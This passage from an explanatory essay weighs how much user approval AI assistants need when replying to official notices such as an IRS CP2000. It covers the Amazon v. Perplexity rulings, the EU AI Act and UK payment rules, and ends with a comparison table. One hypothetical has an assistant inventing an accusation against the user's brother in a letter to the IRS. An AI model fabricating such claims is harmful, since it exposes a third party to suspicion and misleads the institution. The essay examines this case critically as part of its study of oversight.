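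The Ninth Circuit then lifted the order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents can legally use websites for their users. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers don't contact Amazon's directly. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime for customers to use the assistant.

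The ruling means only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer's use of Comet may break Amazon's rules even if it doesn't count as hacking.

The reasoning may not protect newer assistants either, because OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse work on cloud computers, which may contact a website directly. Smith didn't decide whether a company with more control over its assistant could itself be accessing the site. The Act also covers federal government computers, so the question could arise over Maria's IRS account.

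Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also blocked Muse from its store.

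Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

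As of December 2026, a website's owner can try to block assistants and can prohibit them in the site's terms. The courts haven't finally decided when the owner can also sue the company behind an assistant under hacking law.

### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. The article is closer to the second position than the first, because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. These duties don't apply yet.

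The high-risk rules may never apply to Maria's assistant. The Act's high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and software that helps judges interpret facts and law. It doesn't include an assistant that helps someone apply for a benefit or answer a court letter. Maria also wouldn't have the duties of a "deployer", the Act's term for a person or organisation using an AI system, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A provider could still come under the high-risk rules if it designed its assistant for one of the listed uses.

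The Act separately requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is unclear whether this requirement covers an official who reads an AI-written letter sent in Maria's name.

UK payment rules already limit what an assistant can do alone. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Downes explains that fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available in the UK, largely because the rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 are a little more flexible, because they let a customer consent in advance to a series of payments, such as those for a subscription.

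Authentication is the harder requirement for an assistant to meet. For many online payments, the customer has to prove her identity in two ways, such as with a password and a fingerprint, and her approval must be tied to the amount and the recipient. Exceptions include some small or repeated payments. Having to approve a payment gives the customer a chance to stop it, but it doesn't show her whether she owes the money, so a user who saw "£3,000 to HMRC" on her banking app could still approve a mistaken bill.

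The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirmed in March 2026 that consumer law applies to AI agents that retailers use. Downes reports that a retailer is responsible even if another company designed the agent, and that fines can reach 10% of the retailer's worldwide turnover. The CMA suggests human checks, such as having an experienced person regularly review an agent's conversations about returns, which is much less oversight than approving each message in advance. The guidance covers agents that work for businesses, so it doesn't determine what Maria's own assistant may do.

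US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. The draft has no legal force. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes it as very close to the paper's own proposals for access to websites.

### A deadline tonight and an unreachable user

Suppose it is the last day to petition the Tax Court, and Maria is unconscious in hospital. Her assistant has prepared a petition but can't reach her or anyone with authority to act for her.

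If a person must approve every consequential action, the assistant can't file, and Maria loses her chance to go to the Tax Court before paying. The second position gives a less clear answer, because filing and not filing both have lasting effects. Filing would protect her right to a hearing, but she generally couldn't then drop the case and claim a refund instead. Under the third position, the answer depends on what she said beforehand. "File a petition if you can't reach me" would give the assistant much better authority to file than "deal with my post".

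The court's rules might let Maria review the petition after the deadline without losing her rights. The assistant shouldn't sign the petition as Maria, since she hasn't read it. But under Rule 60, if someone files on time without proper authority, the court must give the taxpayer a reasonable time to ratify the case before dismissing it for that reason. Courts might not apply this rule to a petition filed by software, and even if they did, the assistant would first need a way to submit it without pretending that Maria had signed.

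### An assistant that is more accurate than its user

Suppose an assistant gets 98 of 100 replies right. Its user reviews them all and corrects one of the two mistakes, but she also misunderstands three good replies and makes them wrong. Her review increases the number of wrong replies from two to four.

This is a serious problem for the first position if the purpose of approval is to prevent mistakes. Its defenders can answer that the user knows things the assistant doesn't, including what she wants. Maria might prefer to pay a small amount she doesn't owe rather than send the IRS her financial records, and even an assistant that is excellent at tax might not know that.

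The second position would allow a more accurate assistant to do more alone, but accuracy doesn't make an action easier to undo, and the assistant's few mistakes could be very expensive. The third position gives Maria the choice, just as she may trust an accountant who knows more than she does. Even a very accurate assistant still wouldn't meet the IRS's rules on who may represent Maria.

### A user who can't understand the notice

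Suppose Maria's neighbour gets a CP2000 notice but reads very little English. Asking him to approve the reply would add little protection, because he would rely on the same assistant to explain it.

The first position could replace his approval with that of a relative or tax adviser who understands the letter and has authority to help. This would protect him better, but he may not know anyone suitable or be able to pay for an adviser. The second position would let the assistant ask for more time while he looked for help.

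The third position depends on what it means to be competent. The neighbour can competently decide to hire an accountant without understanding tax law. Choosing an AI assistant is riskier because he has less protection if the assistant is wrong. If he couldn't understand the decision to delegate at all, this position wouldn't support relying on his permission.

Unlike the others, the institution can make the notice easier to understand, by translating the letter or providing an interpreter. If it insists on personal review without doing either, it may be asking for a signature he can't honestly give.

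### A reply that accuses someone else

Maria sold some shares and forgot, so she doesn't recognize the sale in her notice. Her assistant finds an email in which her brother mentions her brokerage account, and it writes to the IRS that he must have sold the shares without permission.

Her brother could now face questions from the IRS, and a correction might not remove all suspicion. The first two positions require review because the accusation is serious and affects someone who never agreed to use the assistant. But Maria's approval may not protect him, because if she is worried about the tax bill, she may be too ready to believe the assistant's explanation.

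Even the third position doesn't support sending this letter unread. Maria may delegate what she is entitled to do herself, but that doesn't include inventing accusations. She could honestly report a suspicion, but she can't honestly believe an accusation she has never seen. The IRS could accept the letter as a reply and refuse to treat it as evidence against her brother until someone had checked it. He would still have no easy way to find out that the assistant had named him.

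### Where the positions agree

The four positions disagree less about particular actions than their general arguments suggest. In the table, "yes" means the assistant may act without the user reviewing that action. The entries describe official notices in general. On a CP2000, Maria needs to sign the response form whether she agrees with the change or disputes it, so the rules for signing apply in both cases.

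| Action | A person approves | Depends on the stakes | The adult chooses | The institution decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the letter | Yes, if it admits nothing | Yes, if it admits nothing | Yes | Yes, through an accepted channel | All can allow it |
| Ask for time | Yes, if it makes no claims about the case | Yes | Yes, if she delegated this | Yes, if its rules allow such requests | All can allow it |
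| Send records | No | Only records she specified in advance | Yes, if she delegated this | Often, through an accepted channel | They disagree |
| Pay | No | Only small bills she could still dispute | Yes, within her limits | Usually, though her bank may require approval | They disagree |
| Dispute | No | No | Yes, if she chose the grounds | Not if she must sign personally | Most require review |
| Agree | No | No | Only if she knowingly authorised this agreement | Not if she must sign personally | Most require review |
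| Sign a declaration that she has read or understood something | No | No | No, because she can't delegate her own knowledge | No | All require review |
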